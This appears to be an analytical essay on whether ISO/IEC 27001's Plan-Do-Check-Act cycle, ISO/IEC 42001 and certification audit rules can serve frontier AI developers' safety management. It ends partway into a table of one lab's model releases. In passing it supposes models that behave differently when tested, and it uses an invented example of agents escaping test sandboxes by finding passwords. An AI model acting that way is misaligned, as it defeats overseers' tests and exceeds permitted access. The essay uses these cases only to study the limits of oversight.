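# Is ISO 27001's Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle a usable template for safety management at frontier AI developers?

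## What is the ISO 27001 management cycle, and why apply it to AI developers?

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An organisation that follows it can ask an outside firm to audit and certify its arrangements. Certification is voluntary, and organisations often seek it to reassure customers, partners and regulators. ISO puts the number of certified organisations in the tens of thousands. People who teach the standard usually describe it as a Plan-Do-Check-Act (PDCA) cycle, in which an organisation sets objectives and controls, carries them out, measures the results and corrects what fell short. The question is whether a company that trains the most capable AI models could run its safety work the same way, and what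 it would get from doing so.

*Introducing ISO/IEC 27001:2013 and ISO/IEC 27002:2013* (Nash, 2014) traces the standard to Britain in the late 1980s, when the Department of Trade and Industry saw that a lack of security guidance was holding UK companies back. The department commissioned a code of practice, which became a British Standard, BS 7799, in 1995. A companion standard for certification followed in 1999, and both became international standards in 2005. ISO and IEC revised ISO/IEC 27001 in 2013 and again in October 2022. Certified organisations had until 31 October 2025 to move to the 2022 edition, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, and that edition is still current.

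### Management-system standards and product standards

A management system is the policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to pursue stated objectives. Standards for such systems specify "not what to manufacture but how to manage the process", as David Brewer, who presented alongside Nash, put it. For example, a product standard for electric kettles might limit how hot the handle may get, which a laboratory can measure. ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, instead requires the kettle manufacturer to set quality objectives, assign responsibility for them, check whether it is meeting them and fix any shortfalls. Certification also differs between the two kinds of standard. In product certification, the certifier verifies that a product meets requirements in a contract, regulation or specification, according to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF).

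ISO/IEC 27001 is a management-system standard, so it leaves most security decisions to the organisation. The organisation sets its own criteria for which risks it will accept, assesses its risks against them and chooses controls to reduce those risks. An annex lists 93 controls, including staff screening, access rights and the handling of storage media. The organisation compares its choices with that list, then records which controls it has chosen or left out, and why, in a Statement of Applicability. It may leave out any control in the annex if it can justify the omission, but it must meet every requirement in the standard's main clauses, numbered 4 to 10. The 2013 edition described the annex as a "comprehensive list" of controls, but ANSI notes that ISO and IEC downgraded it to a list of possible controls in 2022.

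Two certified companies can therefore protect themselves in very different ways and to different depths. In the introduction to the current edition, ISO (2022) describes the standard as a means to assess whether an organisation can meet its "own information security requirements". Some of these come from regulators, customers and other interested parties, and the organisation must find out what they require. But under a line added in the 2022 edition, it also determines which of those requirements its management system will address. A certificate is thus evidence that a company manages itself towards targets it played a large part in setting, which is probably the most important thing to know about the standard when applying it to AI.

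### Where the cycle comes from

The cycle comes from factory quality control. In a 1939 book, the American statistician Walter Shewhart arranged three steps of mass production (specification, production and inspection) in a circle instead of a line. He compared them to forming a hypothesis, running an experiment and testing the hypothesis. W. Edwards Deming, who had edited Shewhart's lectures, taught a four-step version in Japan in 1950 (design, production, sales and research). Japanese executives then recast it as Plan-Do-Check-Act, according to Masaaki Imai, the only source for this account. *Circling Back* (Moen and Norman, 2010) notes that Imai did not identify the executives and that nobody has ever claimed credit for the revision.

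Deming disowned PDCA in a 1990 letter, calling it a "corruption" and insisting on "study" instead of "check", which he said means "to hold back" in English. In the version that Moen and two colleagues developed from Deming's, users write down a prediction and then compare the data with it, so a wrong prediction teaches them something even when the outcome is acceptable. Moen writes in *Foundation and History of the PDSA Cycle* that PDCA serves implementation and compliance. He worked with Deming for years and is hardly neutral. Still, a company can check that it did everything it planned and never find out that it misunderstood what it was dealing with, which is a real danger for developers whose models behave unexpectedly.

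### From a named model to a set of clauses

Introductions to ISO/IEC 27001 still tend to present Plan-Do-Check-Act (PDCA) as its official method, which it was in the first edition. ISO (2005) adopted the model by name, applied it to every process in the management system and included a diagram of it. "Plan" meant establishing policy, objectives, processes and procedures. "Do" meant putting them into operation. "Check" meant measuring performance against policy, objectives and practical experience, and reporting the results to management. "Act" meant taking corrective and preventive action based on audits and management reviews.

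The 2013 edition of ISO 27001 dropped the explicit Plan-Do-Check-Act model. Ronzani, in a lawyer's note on that edition, calls this the most apparent change and concludes that organisations are now free to use other methods of improvement. Nash, who led the UK delegation on the responsible committee, said only that the new edition "does not emphasise" the cycle as the old one did. The two accounts are compatible because the new edition kept the cycle's activities without the label. ISO made the change because it had decided that all its management-system standards should share the same structure, clause titles and core text, so that a company could run quality, security and environmental management as a single system. Brewer told a 2014 audience to think of the new text as a blueprint for how a system works, and not as instructions for building one. An organisation has to satisfy effectively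 all the requirements at once, but it can implement them in any order. The introduction to the 2022 edition contains a similar warning that the order of the requirements does not imply an order of implementation.

Readers of the current standard find the cycle in its clauses. Ronzani matched the 2013 clauses to the four steps. The main clauses kept their titles in the 2022 edition, so the match still applies.

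| Step | Clauses of the 2022 edition | What the organisation does there |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 4 Context of the organization; 5 Leadership; 6 Planning; 7 Support | Sets the system's scope, policy and roles; designs its risk assessment; chooses controls; sets objectives; provides people and resources |
| Do | 8 Operation | Runs its processes; carries out the risk assessments and the treatment plan |
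| Check | 9 Performance evaluation | Monitors and measures; audits itself; holds management reviews |
| Act | 10 Improvement | Deals with failures to meet requirements and removes their causes; keeps improving the system |

The standard's clauses fit the four steps loosely in places. Ronzani puts staff competence and awareness under "Plan", whereas Kaoru Ishikawa, who revised the Japanese cycle in the 1980s, put education and training under "Do". Risk assessment appears twice, because an organisation designs the method under clause 6 and applies it under clause 8. This doesn't cause problems for auditors, who work from the clauses and don't need the four steps.

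This matters to anyone proposing the cycle for AI, because "run PDCA" and "meet ISO/IEC 27001" are now separate proposals. A developer could meet the clauses with several loops running at different speeds, such as a fast one for each model and a slow one for the whole company. The 2005 version also placed preventive action in the "Act" step, next to corrective action. Nash notes that the 2013 revision replaced it with "actions to address risks and opportunities", which come earlier in the standard, under planning. Anticipating problems is now mostly part of the risk assessment, so it depends heavily on the foresight of the people who write that assessment.

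### Who writes, who audits and who oversees the auditors

ISO and IEC write the standards through committees of experts from national standards bodies, and a draft needs the approval of at least 75% of the national bodies that vote. ISO does not audit anyone or issue certificates, so a company that describes itself as "certified by ISO" is mistaken. ISO also forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification.

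A certification body is an independent firm that audits an organisation's management system and, if satisfied, issues the certificate. This is a third-party audit, the only kind that can lead to certification. ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* distinguishes it from first-party audits, which organisations run on themselves, and from second-party audits, which are also external (typically a customer inspecting a supplier). The same page explains that auditors can only certify against requirements, so the many ISO documents that contain only guidance never lead to a certificate. ISO/IEC 27001 contains requirements, so organisations can be certified against it.

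Accreditation bodies check that certification bodies work to international standards, in this case usually ISO/IEC 17021-1. As ISO explains, the job normally falls to the national accreditation body of the country where the certificate is issued. In Britain that is UKAS. Accreditation bodies have their own worldwide organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated. It began work on 1 January 2026, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*, and took over from the IAF and its sister body for laboratories.

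This arrangement has some weaknesses. Accreditation is optional, so an unaccredited firm can still sell certificates, and ISO only advises buyers to check for it. The organisation under audit picks its own certification body. Anyone who doubts a certificate has to complain first to the firm that issued it. None of the bodies involved is a regulator, so a certification body can refuse or withdraw a certificate but cannot order a company to take a product off the market.

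### Frontier AI developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier AI developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Their models are learned, meaning their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. No engineer can read through one and list what it will do, so the labs have to find out largely by testing.

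Labs describe how they do this in safety frameworks, their published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. A typical commitment is to put stronger safeguards in place before releasing a model if tests suggest it could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon.

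A framework of this sort already resembles the management cycle a little. The lab plans when it names a capability and a threshold, it checks when it runs the tests, and its safeguards are controls. The case for borrowing the rest of the cycle is that a lab writes its own framework and can rewrite it. To meet a management-system standard as well, it would have to run scheduled internal audits, report the results to top management, and record and act on every failure to meet a requirement. To be certified, it would also have to let an outsider review all this. The auditors and auditing rules already exist, which is not true of most proposals for overseeing AI.

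ISO/IEC 27001 concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, which is only part of a lab's safety work. It fits the protection of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, because stealing them is a breach of confidentiality. But a model could deceive its users, or help one of them make a weapon, even if all the company's files were secure. Covering those harms would mean keeping the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle but applying it to more than information security.

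### ISO/IEC 42001, the version for AI

ISO and IEC did roughly this in December 2023, when they published ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO (2023) calls the world's first standard for an AI management system. ISO's public description of the standard refers to organisations using "the Plan-Do-Check-Act methodology", although that label was removed from the text of ISO/IEC 27001 ten years earlier. Adoption is still spreading. The Slovenian standards institute published its edition of the European version in May 2026 (SIST, 2026).

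The text follows the shared structure, with the same seven clauses from "Context of the organization" to "Improvement" and a Statement of Applicability. The main addition is the AI system impact assessment, which ISO (2023) defines as a documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing impacts on individuals, groups and societies. An organisation plans it under clause 6 and carries it out under clause 8. The impact assessment starts from what the organisation's AI could do to other people, whereas an information security assessment starts from what could happen to the organisation's information. The impact assessment must also cover foreseeable misuse, according to Davies in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*.

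The standard's introduction acknowledges that machine learning changes how organisations develop and justify their systems, and that systems which continue learning in use need special consideration, but the standard does not turn these points into technical requirements. The introduction says it does not give "specific guidance on management processes", and ISO's description contrasts the standard with looking at the details of particular AI applications. Davies finds it "light on detail" and notes that each organisation decides for itself what to monitor and measure. ISO and IEC also wrote it for any organisation that provides or uses AI products, so the same clauses apply to a shop with a customer-service chatbot and a lab training a frontier model.

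Because the standard is general, Davies thinks it will suit organisations that are already developing their own frameworks and disappoint those that want a complete template. The labs belong to the first group. A lab could supply the thresholds and tests from its safety framework and take the audits, reviews and records from ISO/IEC 42001. So the proposal to apply the cycle to AI has already been partly tried, at least on paper. But ISO/IEC 42001 was not written with frontier developers particularly in mind, and it is harder to establish whether the cycle would work under the conditions those companies face.

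### Three tests for the cycle

The first issue is whether the cycle can keep pace with AI development. Under ISO/IEC 27001, an organisation sets its own schedule for internal audits and repeated risk assessments. That is reasonable for an office network that changes gradually. But a lab may train, adjust and release models several times between audits, and evidence about an earlier model may have little bearing on the one customers are using now.

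The cycle also has to make a lab learn from incidents. The standard separates the duty of correction, which is to fix or contain a failure, from the duty of corrective action, which is to remove its cause so that it does not recur. An engineer can usually do both for a misconfigured server in an afternoon. When a learned model misbehaves, the lab may be able to block the behaviour within hours and still not know what in the training produced it. If nobody had foreseen the behaviour, the lab may also have had no requirement for it to violate, in which case it is not obvious that the duty to act applies.

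The last test is whether the certificate is useful to customers and governments. They mostly want to know about the model, such as whether it will help with an attack or whether it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. An auditor who certifies a lab's management system has examined policies, records and people. The certificate is therefore only very useful if there is some reason to think that a well-run system produces a safe model. That link is much harder to establish for learned models than for simple products such as kettles.

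## What does each step require of an AI developer, and what does it leave open?

An auditor assessing a lab would go through the standard clause by clause, asking for a document, a record or a person to interview for each. To use the cycle for safety work, a lab would have to read "safety" wherever ISO/IEC 27001 (*Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, 2022) has "information security". Most of the clauses still make sense after this change, but the risk assessment needs more work because the standard ties it to information and the ways a company can lose it.

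### Scope and leadership

Clause 4.3 requires the lab to decide which of its activities the management system covers and to record the decision. The lab must consider the issues that affect its safety work, the demands of customers, regulators and others, and its dependence on other organisations, such as a cloud company that hosts its training runs. An auditor can check that the lab has a written scope, considered these points and applies the system to everything in scope.

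The lab decides what its management system covers. It could include the service it sells and exclude the research computers on which it trains and first tests new models. An auditor might find that inconsistent with the risks the lab has listed, but no clause requires the lab to include training.

A narrow scope can also lower the rank of the managers involved. When a management system covers only part of an organisation, "top management" means the people who run that part, according to a note in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the text of the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. The head of one product division could then sign everything without the chief executive seeing it. Readers of a lab's certificate should probably check its scope first.

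Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to set a policy, provide resources, and assign responsibility for keeping the system in line with the standard and for reporting on how it performs. In a lab this would mean a written safety policy, a list of roles, and a budget for test staff and computing time. An auditor can read these and interview the executives to check whether they know what they approved.

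The policy and objectives must also be compatible with the company's strategic direction, but the standard doesn't require the company to change its strategy to fit the policy. A lab that aims to release models before its competitors can meet the standard with a safety policy that fits around its release dates. The lab has to make the policy available to outsiders "as appropriate", so it has no firm duty to publish it.

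### Risk criteria and controls

Clause 6.1.2, on risk assessment, matters most for a lab. The lab must write down its criteria for accepting a risk and for carrying out assessments. It must then identify risks, name an owner for each, estimate how bad and how likely the consequences are, compare the results with its criteria, and rank the risks for treatment. It would then have a description of its method and a register of risks.

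The clause gives an auditor something to check, because it requires repeated risk assessments to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". If two teams used the same method on the same model, and one rated the chance of misuse as low while the other rated it as high, the auditor could ask why. Labs would probably find this requirement harder to meet than banks do, because a bank can draw on records of past thefts and outages, whereas a lab often has to estimate the likelihood of behaviour that no model has yet shown. The clause calls for a "realistic likelihood" but gives no method for estimating it.

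Clause 6.1.3, on risk treatment, requires the lab to choose controls, write a Statement of Applicability, and draw up a treatment plan. The owner of each risk must approve the plan and accept the residual risk, which is what remains after treatment. An auditor can trace a single risk from the register to a control, and from there to evidence that the control is working.

Companies no longer have to select their controls from the annex. The 2005 edition required this, but the *ISO/IEC 27001 Mapping guide* from BSI, Britain's national standards body, lists the requirement among those deleted in 2013. ISO27001security, a website about this family of standards, quotes a note in the 2024 rules for certification bodies. According to the note, an organisation can hold a certificate even if none of its necessary controls come from the annex.

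A lab would need this freedom because the annex includes controls for cabling and clear desks, but none for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. The lab would have to design such controls itself, and the auditor would have no outside list to judge them by. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2024) sets the rules for certification bodies, and its guidance on reviewing controls deals with the ones in the annex.

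### Changes, tests and reviews

Clause 6.3, a single sentence, requires a lab to plan changes to its management system. If the lab rewrote its safety framework, an auditor would expect to see a proposal, an approval and a date, but the clause does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one.

Changes to a model come under clause 8, which requires the lab to reassess its risks at planned intervals or when significant changes "are proposed or occur". Since this includes proposed changes, an assessment should come before a major release. An auditor can compare the release log with the risk assessments to find any release that lacks one. But the standard does not define "significant". A new generation of model surely qualifies, but the lab decides whether to reassess after extra training on an existing model, access to a new tool or a change to its standing instructions, any of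 which could also alter how the model behaves.

Clause 9.1 requires the lab to determine what it will measure, how, when, and who will measure and analyse it, and says the methods should produce comparable and reproducible results. A competent auditor can test the lab's work against these requirements. If a lab reports that a behaviour occurs in fewer than 1% of runs, for example, it needs about 300 independent runs to support that figure with 95% confidence, even if it has never seen the behaviour. This is because at a true rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who knew this could reject a test of 50 runs, but one who didn't might well pass it because it had a test plan, a result and a signature.

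Clause 9.2 requires the lab to have a programme of internal audits that sets how often they take place, uses objective and impartial auditors, and reports the results to the relevant managers. The audits check whether the management system meets the standard and the lab's own requirements, and whether staff follow it. A team that designed the tests for dangerous capabilities could not credibly audit them. This may be difficult in a small field, because the people best able to find fault with a test are often the ones who built it.

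In the management review, clause 9.3 requires top management to consider trends in nonconformities, test and audit results, progress towards objectives, feedback from interested parties, and the state of the risk treatment plan. The lab would keep minutes, which an auditor could compare with this list. After an accident, executives would find it hard to claim that nobody had told them about the risks. The review must lead to decisions about improvements and any changes needed, but executives may decide that nothing needs to change.

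### What an auditor can hold a lab to

A lab that met these clauses would have a named owner for every risk it had identified, written criteria for accepting risks, dated records of its tests, executives who had reviewed the results, and a duty to reassess after major changes. These requirements are useful because, for example, if a lab loosened a limit in its safety framework a week before a release, an outside auditor could find records of the change.

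Clauses 4 to 10 require an organisation to treat risks, control processes, correct failures and mitigate adverse effects. They do not set a level of harm that a lab must stay below, or require it to halt training or withhold a release. A lab could meet any of the requirements by stopping work on a model, or by adding a filter and continuing.

Even the lab's own risk limit is flexible. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) is the final draft of the July 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, the companion volume that explains the concepts. It describes treatment as continuing, "ideally", until the risk is acceptable to the organisation. ISO/IEC 27001 requires risk owners to accept the residual risk, but does not state that this risk must fall within the lab's criteria. An auditor would probably challenge an owner who accepted more risk than the criteria allowed,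 but the lab could respond by revising the criteria.

The cycle can help enforce a stopping rule, but only after someone has written one. Suppose a lab's safety framework states that staff must suspend a training run once a test result passes some threshold. Internal audits check the lab against its own requirements, so continuing the run past the threshold would be a nonconformity, and the lab would have to act on it under clause 10.2. A legal limit would have a similar effect, because the lab's policy must include a commitment to satisfy applicable requirements.

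### Two labs with different limits

An invented example shows how much this leaves to the developer. Two labs, Alder and Birch, are each developing an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Each tests its agent in a sandbox, a set of computers meant to be isolated. Both have identified the risk that the agent will act outside the sandbox, for instance by finding a password and logging in to another machine. Alder tolerates this in up to 1% of test runs and Birch in up to 10%. They run the same 2,000 tests, and each agent acts outside the sandbox in 80 of them, or 4%.

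| Clause | Alder (tolerates 1%) | Birch (tolerates 10%) | What an auditor can confirm at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 Scope | All research and customer systems | Only the systems for testing and selling agents | A written scope that includes the sandbox |
| 5 Leadership | Chief executive approves the policy | Head of the agents division approves it | A policy, assigned roles and resources |
| 6.1.2 Risk assessment | 4% is over the limit, so the risk needs treatment | 4% is within the limit, so the risk ranks low | The lab applied its own criteria |
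| 6.1.3 Risk treatment | Cuts the sandbox off from all other networks; an alert stops the run | Gives the sandbox its own network, still connected to the internet; staff read the logs weekly | Both controls appear in the Statement of Applicability and are working; the risk owner has signed |
| 6.3 Planned changes | Plans to lower its limit to 0.5% next year | Raised its limit from 5% to 10% last year | A proposal, an approval and a date |
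| 8.2 Reassessment | Before every model update or new tool | Every year, and before each new generation of model | Assessments match the lab's schedule and its definition of a significant change |
| 9.1 Measurement | Repeats the 2,000 runs with the new controls; 16 escapes, or 0.8% | Keeps the first result of 80 escapes, or 4% | The records support the figures |
| 9.2 Internal audit | Every three months | Every year | Impartial auditors follow the programme |
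| 9.3 Management review | Executives see 0.8% and approve release | Division managers see 4% and approve release | Minutes cover every required input |

Both labs can conform to ISO 27001. Both adopted network segregation and monitoring for anomalous behaviour, which are controls from the standard's annex, and the annex is worded broadly enough to fit either lab's version. A certification body might question Birch on whether 10% is sensible, but it would struggle to identify a requirement that Birch had failed to meet.

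ISO's environmental standard, ISO 14001, has the same clause structure as ISO/IEC 27001. According to the final draft of its latest edition, ISO's *Environmental management systems*, two organisations doing similar work can have different performance goals, "yet both can conform to the requirements of this document". The previous edition, ISO (2015), contains the same sentence except for the name it gives the document. The draft also warns that adopting the standard will not in itself guarantee optimal environmental outcomes. ISO/IEC 27001 has no statement this explicit, but it also leaves performance goals to the organisation.

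If each lab's customers ran a million tasks a day and the test rates held in the real world, which they might not, Alder's agent would act outside its permitted bounds 8,000 times a day and Birch's 40,000 times. Birch's limit would allow 100,000 times a day.

Alder also runs a greater risk of an adverse audit finding. If it released an agent that escaped in 1.2% of runs, it would breach its own criteria and the auditor could record a nonconformity, whereas Birch could release one that escaped in 9% of runs without breaching its criteria. A lab that mainly wants a clean audit therefore has a reason to set lenient limits, and no clause gives it a reason to set stricter ones.

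In practice, an outsider could not be sure that Alder was safer than Birch. The example assumed that both labs used the same test, but Clause 9.1 concerns the comparability of a lab's own results and does not require different labs to use the same test. If Birch had left tempting passwords around its sandbox and Alder had not, a 10% limit at Birch might be stricter in effect than a 1% limit at Alder. A customer would need to see both the limit and the test, and the standard does not require a lab to publish either. Yin and Schmeidler, who surveyed users of ISO 14001, start from a similar worry that standardised management systems can look alike from outside even when organisations implement them very differently.

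### From protecting information to protecting people

The sandbox example fits ISO/IEC 27001 only as long as the agent threatens the lab's information. Clause 6.1.2 requires the organisation to identify risks from the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Information is confidential if unauthorised people cannot see it, has integrity if it is accurate and complete, and is available if authorised people can use it when they need to. An agent that opens staff files breaches confidentiality. But if it breaks into a hospital's booking system and deletes appointments, the patients suffer most of the harm, and the hospital's records are outside the scope of the lab's management system. The lab might still list the event as a source of lawsuits or lost customers, but those are a poor measure of the harm to patients.

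The final draft of ISO/IEC 27000 similarly defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and it explains the need for security partly by pointing out that "the organization can suffer" when information leaks or becomes unreliable. Outsiders get some protection, since the draft says that some information belongs to customers and the annex to ISO/IEC 27001 has a control for personal data. But these provisions protect people through information they own or information about them, and an AI agent can hurt someone without touching either.

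Replacing "information" with "the public" also weakens the case for letting an organisation set its own limits. A company whose own designs are stolen suffers much of the loss itself, so it has a reason to choose a sensible limit, although this argument is already weaker for customer data. When a model harms strangers, they suffer most of the damage, while the risk owner who accepted the residual risk works for the lab. The clauses do not require consent from the people exposed to that risk. This is probably the most serious objection to carrying the clauses over unchanged.

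Keeping services available can conflict with public safety. If a lab takes a misbehaving model offline, paying customers can't use it, which an information security assessment would count as a loss. The annex includes controls for backup equipment and for keeping services running during disruption, but public safety may sometimes require a service that staff can shut down quickly and keep shut. A lab that ran information security and safety through one management system would need to decide in advance which takes priority.

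ISO/IEC 42001 partly addresses this. Clause 6.1.2 requires a lab to assess a risk's potential consequences for "individuals and societies" as well as for itself, and the separate impact assessment also covers these effects. Harm to the patients in the hospital example would therefore count even if it didn't affect the lab. But the lab still decides how much harm to tolerate, because it sets the criteria for acceptable risk and designates the managers who accept the risk that remains.

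European officials have found the organisation-centred approach unsuitable for the AI Act. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that existing international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, and it finds "fundamental differences" between this and addressing risks to individuals. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires.

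CEN, the European standards committee, is drafting an alternative called *AI Risk Management*, which sets out a process for finding hazards in an AI system and for estimating and controlling the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The drafters finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the European Commission ahead of a public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). A revised scope was still awaiting approval in February 2026.

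The alternative also has problems. JRC notes that the Commission's request for standards covers high-risk AI systems and excludes the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models, so the draft would reach a frontier model mainly as a component of someone else's product. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) points out that the EU had never before used product standards and the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules, to attest to compliance with fundamental rights.

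ISO/IEC 27001 can still be useful to a lab. In *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, Pötsch (2024) argues that adding AI-specific controls to an existing information security system is an effective way to achieve the cybersecurity that the Act requires. He proposes four additions to the German government's security framework, covering governance, data, models and platforms. The proposal is persuasive for security, where the thing to protect stays the same. But Pötsch notes that his additions emphasise the security side of trustworthy AI, so they don't settle how a lab should weigh harm to the public.

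### Does a general standard have to leave the levels open?

Defenders of ISO/IEC 27001 can reasonably reply that it is meant for every organisation, "regardless of type, size or nature", and that no single limit on risk would suit both a dentist's surgery and a stock exchange. A limit fixed by committee would also be hard to update, and organisations might meet it and do no more. For frontier AI, a limit would also be difficult to set because nobody can yet say with much confidence what rate of sandbox escapes would be safe.

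Laws also leave required levels unspecified. Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems "deliberately open-ended". JRC accepts that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system. Critics who fault ISO/IEC 27001 only for containing no numbers are asking for something that regulators have also struggled to provide.

The reply works as a defence of a general standard, but it is a much weaker reason to rely on that standard for frontier labs. There are few such labs, and they do similar work with similar dangers, so there is little of the variety that justifies leaving limits open. Writing for a particular industry is also normal practice, since ISO and IEC already publish versions of their security guidance for telecommunications, cloud services and energy utilities. Those versions list controls for each sector to consider,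 however, and are not a precedent for setting limits on harm.

A standard can also constrain a developer's choice of limit without setting the number. JRC wants the European accuracy standards to make providers show that the thresholds they choose are "demonstrably appropriate and effective" for the law's objectives, and to spell out the criteria and evidence for the choice. In the sandbox example, such a rule would require Birch to explain why escapes in 10% of runs leave people outside the company adequately protected, but would not require it to adopt Alder's 1%. An assessor could reject the explanation. Under ISO/IEC 27001, Birch only has to set the limit and keep to it.

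## Are yearly audits frequent enough?

A certificate is worth more if an outsider regularly checks that the lab keeps to its own limits. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certification bodies, requires an audit at least about once a year, which is infrequent compared with how often labs release models.

### The certification timetable

The first audit has two stages. According to *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9*, a set of training slides from the accreditation body IAS, auditors in stage 1 read the organisation's documents and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. This includes checking that it plans and carries out internal audits and management reviews. In stage 2, they visit to find out whether the system works in practice. Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate.

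The rest of the timetable appears in the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a form on which India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces the rules. The normal cycle lasts three years. The certification body must carry out a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, the first within 12 months of the decision to certify. In the third year, a recertification audit replaces the surveillance audit.

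Surveillance audits need not cover the whole system. Each one must cover internal audits, management reviews, complaints, changes and the lab's response to earlier nonconformities, but the certification body can spread other areas over several visits. Only the recertification audit has to cover every requirement again.

These rules date from 2015, and ISO (2015) still lists that edition as current. It was last confirmed in 2020, and a further review has now closed. UKAS welcomed one such confirmation because a full revision would have meant retraining auditors and updating systems. JSA's *令和8年度 第2回ISO上層委員会 報告会* (2026), a July 2026 briefing from the Japanese Standards Association, describes the latest revisions by ISO's committee on certification, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 is not among them. The briefing also reports a view within the committee that countries need background information when they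 vote, so that they don't confirm old standards out of habit. Whatever the reason for keeping this standard, ISO and IEC wrote its audit timetable before any frontier lab had applied for a certificate.

### The longest permitted gap

Requiring an audit "once a calendar year" allows gaps of almost 24 months between audits. A lab could have a recertification audit in the first week of January 2028 and its next surveillance audit in the last week of December 2029, and each calendar year would still contain an audit. The 12-month limit would not prevent this because it applies only to the first surveillance audit after initial certification.

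Even that first gap can exceed a year, because the 12 months run from the decision to certify, not from the audit. If auditors find a major nonconformity in stage 2 (one that affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results), the lab has up to six months to fix it before the certification body must repeat the stage. The certification body can often verify the fix from documents alone, so about 18 months could pass between the stage 2 visit and the next one.

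European Accreditation, the association of European accreditation bodies, ruled in *Question 37.12 ISO 17021-1:2015, clause 9.1.3* (2019) that an audit may slip from December into January only as an exception, with a documented reason. The certification body might need to suspend the certificate or find another way to monitor the client in the meantime, and it may not postpone the following year's audit as well. The ruling preserves the number of audits but doesn't require them to be evenly spaced. Certification bodies probably stay closer to 12 months in practice, since they plan the three-year programme in advance, but a customer who needs a maximum gap between audits should ask for one in writing.

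### What auditors see on a visit

Auditors sample the evidence by interviewing some of the staff, watching some of the work and reading some of the records. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2015), the text of ISO/IEC 17021-1, warns that an audit therefore "is not a guarantee of 100 % conformity with requirements". Auditors must tell the client this at the closing meeting and again in their report. The standard calls for "appropriate sampling" but does not set a sample size.

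Suppose a lab made 200 updates to its models in a year and skipped the required risk assessment for 10 of them. An auditor who checked 10 updates at random would have a 41% chance of finding at least one of the omissions. Checking 13 would raise the chance to about half. An auditor can do better by picking the updates most likely to lack an assessment, such as those released in a hurry, but needs to know the lab's work well enough to guess which those are.

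The sample depends on how long the auditors stay. A certification body must have a documented method for calculating the time each client's audit needs, excluding travel, based on factors such as the complexity of the client's system, the number of sites, its use of contractors, the risks of its products and the results of earlier audits. For ISO/IEC 27001, ISO (2024) adds a binding annex on audit time. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, has a similar annex, and auditors may divide the calculated time among themselves but not reduce it.

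Under the 2015 version of the ISO/IEC 27001 rules, certification bodies calculated audit time starting from the number of people working within the system's scope. Gomez, Buick and colleagues note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) that Anthropic had 1,300 staff by 2025. An organisation of that size would have been due about 20 auditor-days for its first audit, before adjustments for complexity. Certification bodies typically allow about a third of that for a surveillance audit, which would be six or seven days.

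Headcount is a poor guide to how much there is to check at a lab. A small team can train a model that millions of people use. If a lab hands more of its work to AI agents, its headcount may fall while the work that needs checking increases. The certification body can add audit time for complexity and risk, but only if it recognises the need.

### Audits outside the timetable

Normally the certification body agrees the audit dates with the client in advance and names the auditors, so that the client can object to any of them. It can also audit at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint, respond to a change, or follow up on a client whose certificate it has suspended. It must tell clients beforehand under what conditions it might do this. Under the rule, such audits "may be necessary", and the certification body decides when they are.

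The certification body can respond to a change only if it hears about it. A client must report, without delay, anything that may affect its ability to keep meeting the standard. The examples include new owners, changes in key managerial or technical staff, a different scope, and major changes to the management system and its processes, but not a new model. A lab that develops a much more capable model using its existing procedures can reasonably argue that its management system hasn't changed and that it has nothing to report. But from a safety point of view, the unchanged procedures are a reason to report the model, because procedures that suited the old model may not suit the new one.

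The rules allow a certification body to monitor a lab between visits by asking questions, requesting documents and reading the lab's public statements, including the reports published with new models. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the body to adapt its surveillance programme to the risks of the client's AI systems and to justify the result. An auditor of a frontier lab therefore can't assume that a yearly visit is enough, although the requirement doesn't set a shorter interval.

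ISO and IEC also allow schedules other than yearly audits. A note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 says that a certification scheme for a particular industry can use a cycle other than three years. According to JSA, ISO and IEC are developing ISO/IEC 42007, a guide to designing certification schemes for AI systems, partly because AI keeps learning and changing. A new scheme for frontier labs could therefore require more frequent audits within the accreditation system.

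### One lab's first year with a certificate

Anthropic announced on 13 January 2025 that Schellman had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001, and described the certificate as independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks (Anthropic, 2025). The decision to certify came no later than the announcement, so the first surveillance audit was due by 13 January 2026. Between the announcement and that deadline, Anthropic released seven models on six dates.

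| Release date | Model | Days until the latest date for the first surveillance audit |
|---|---|---|
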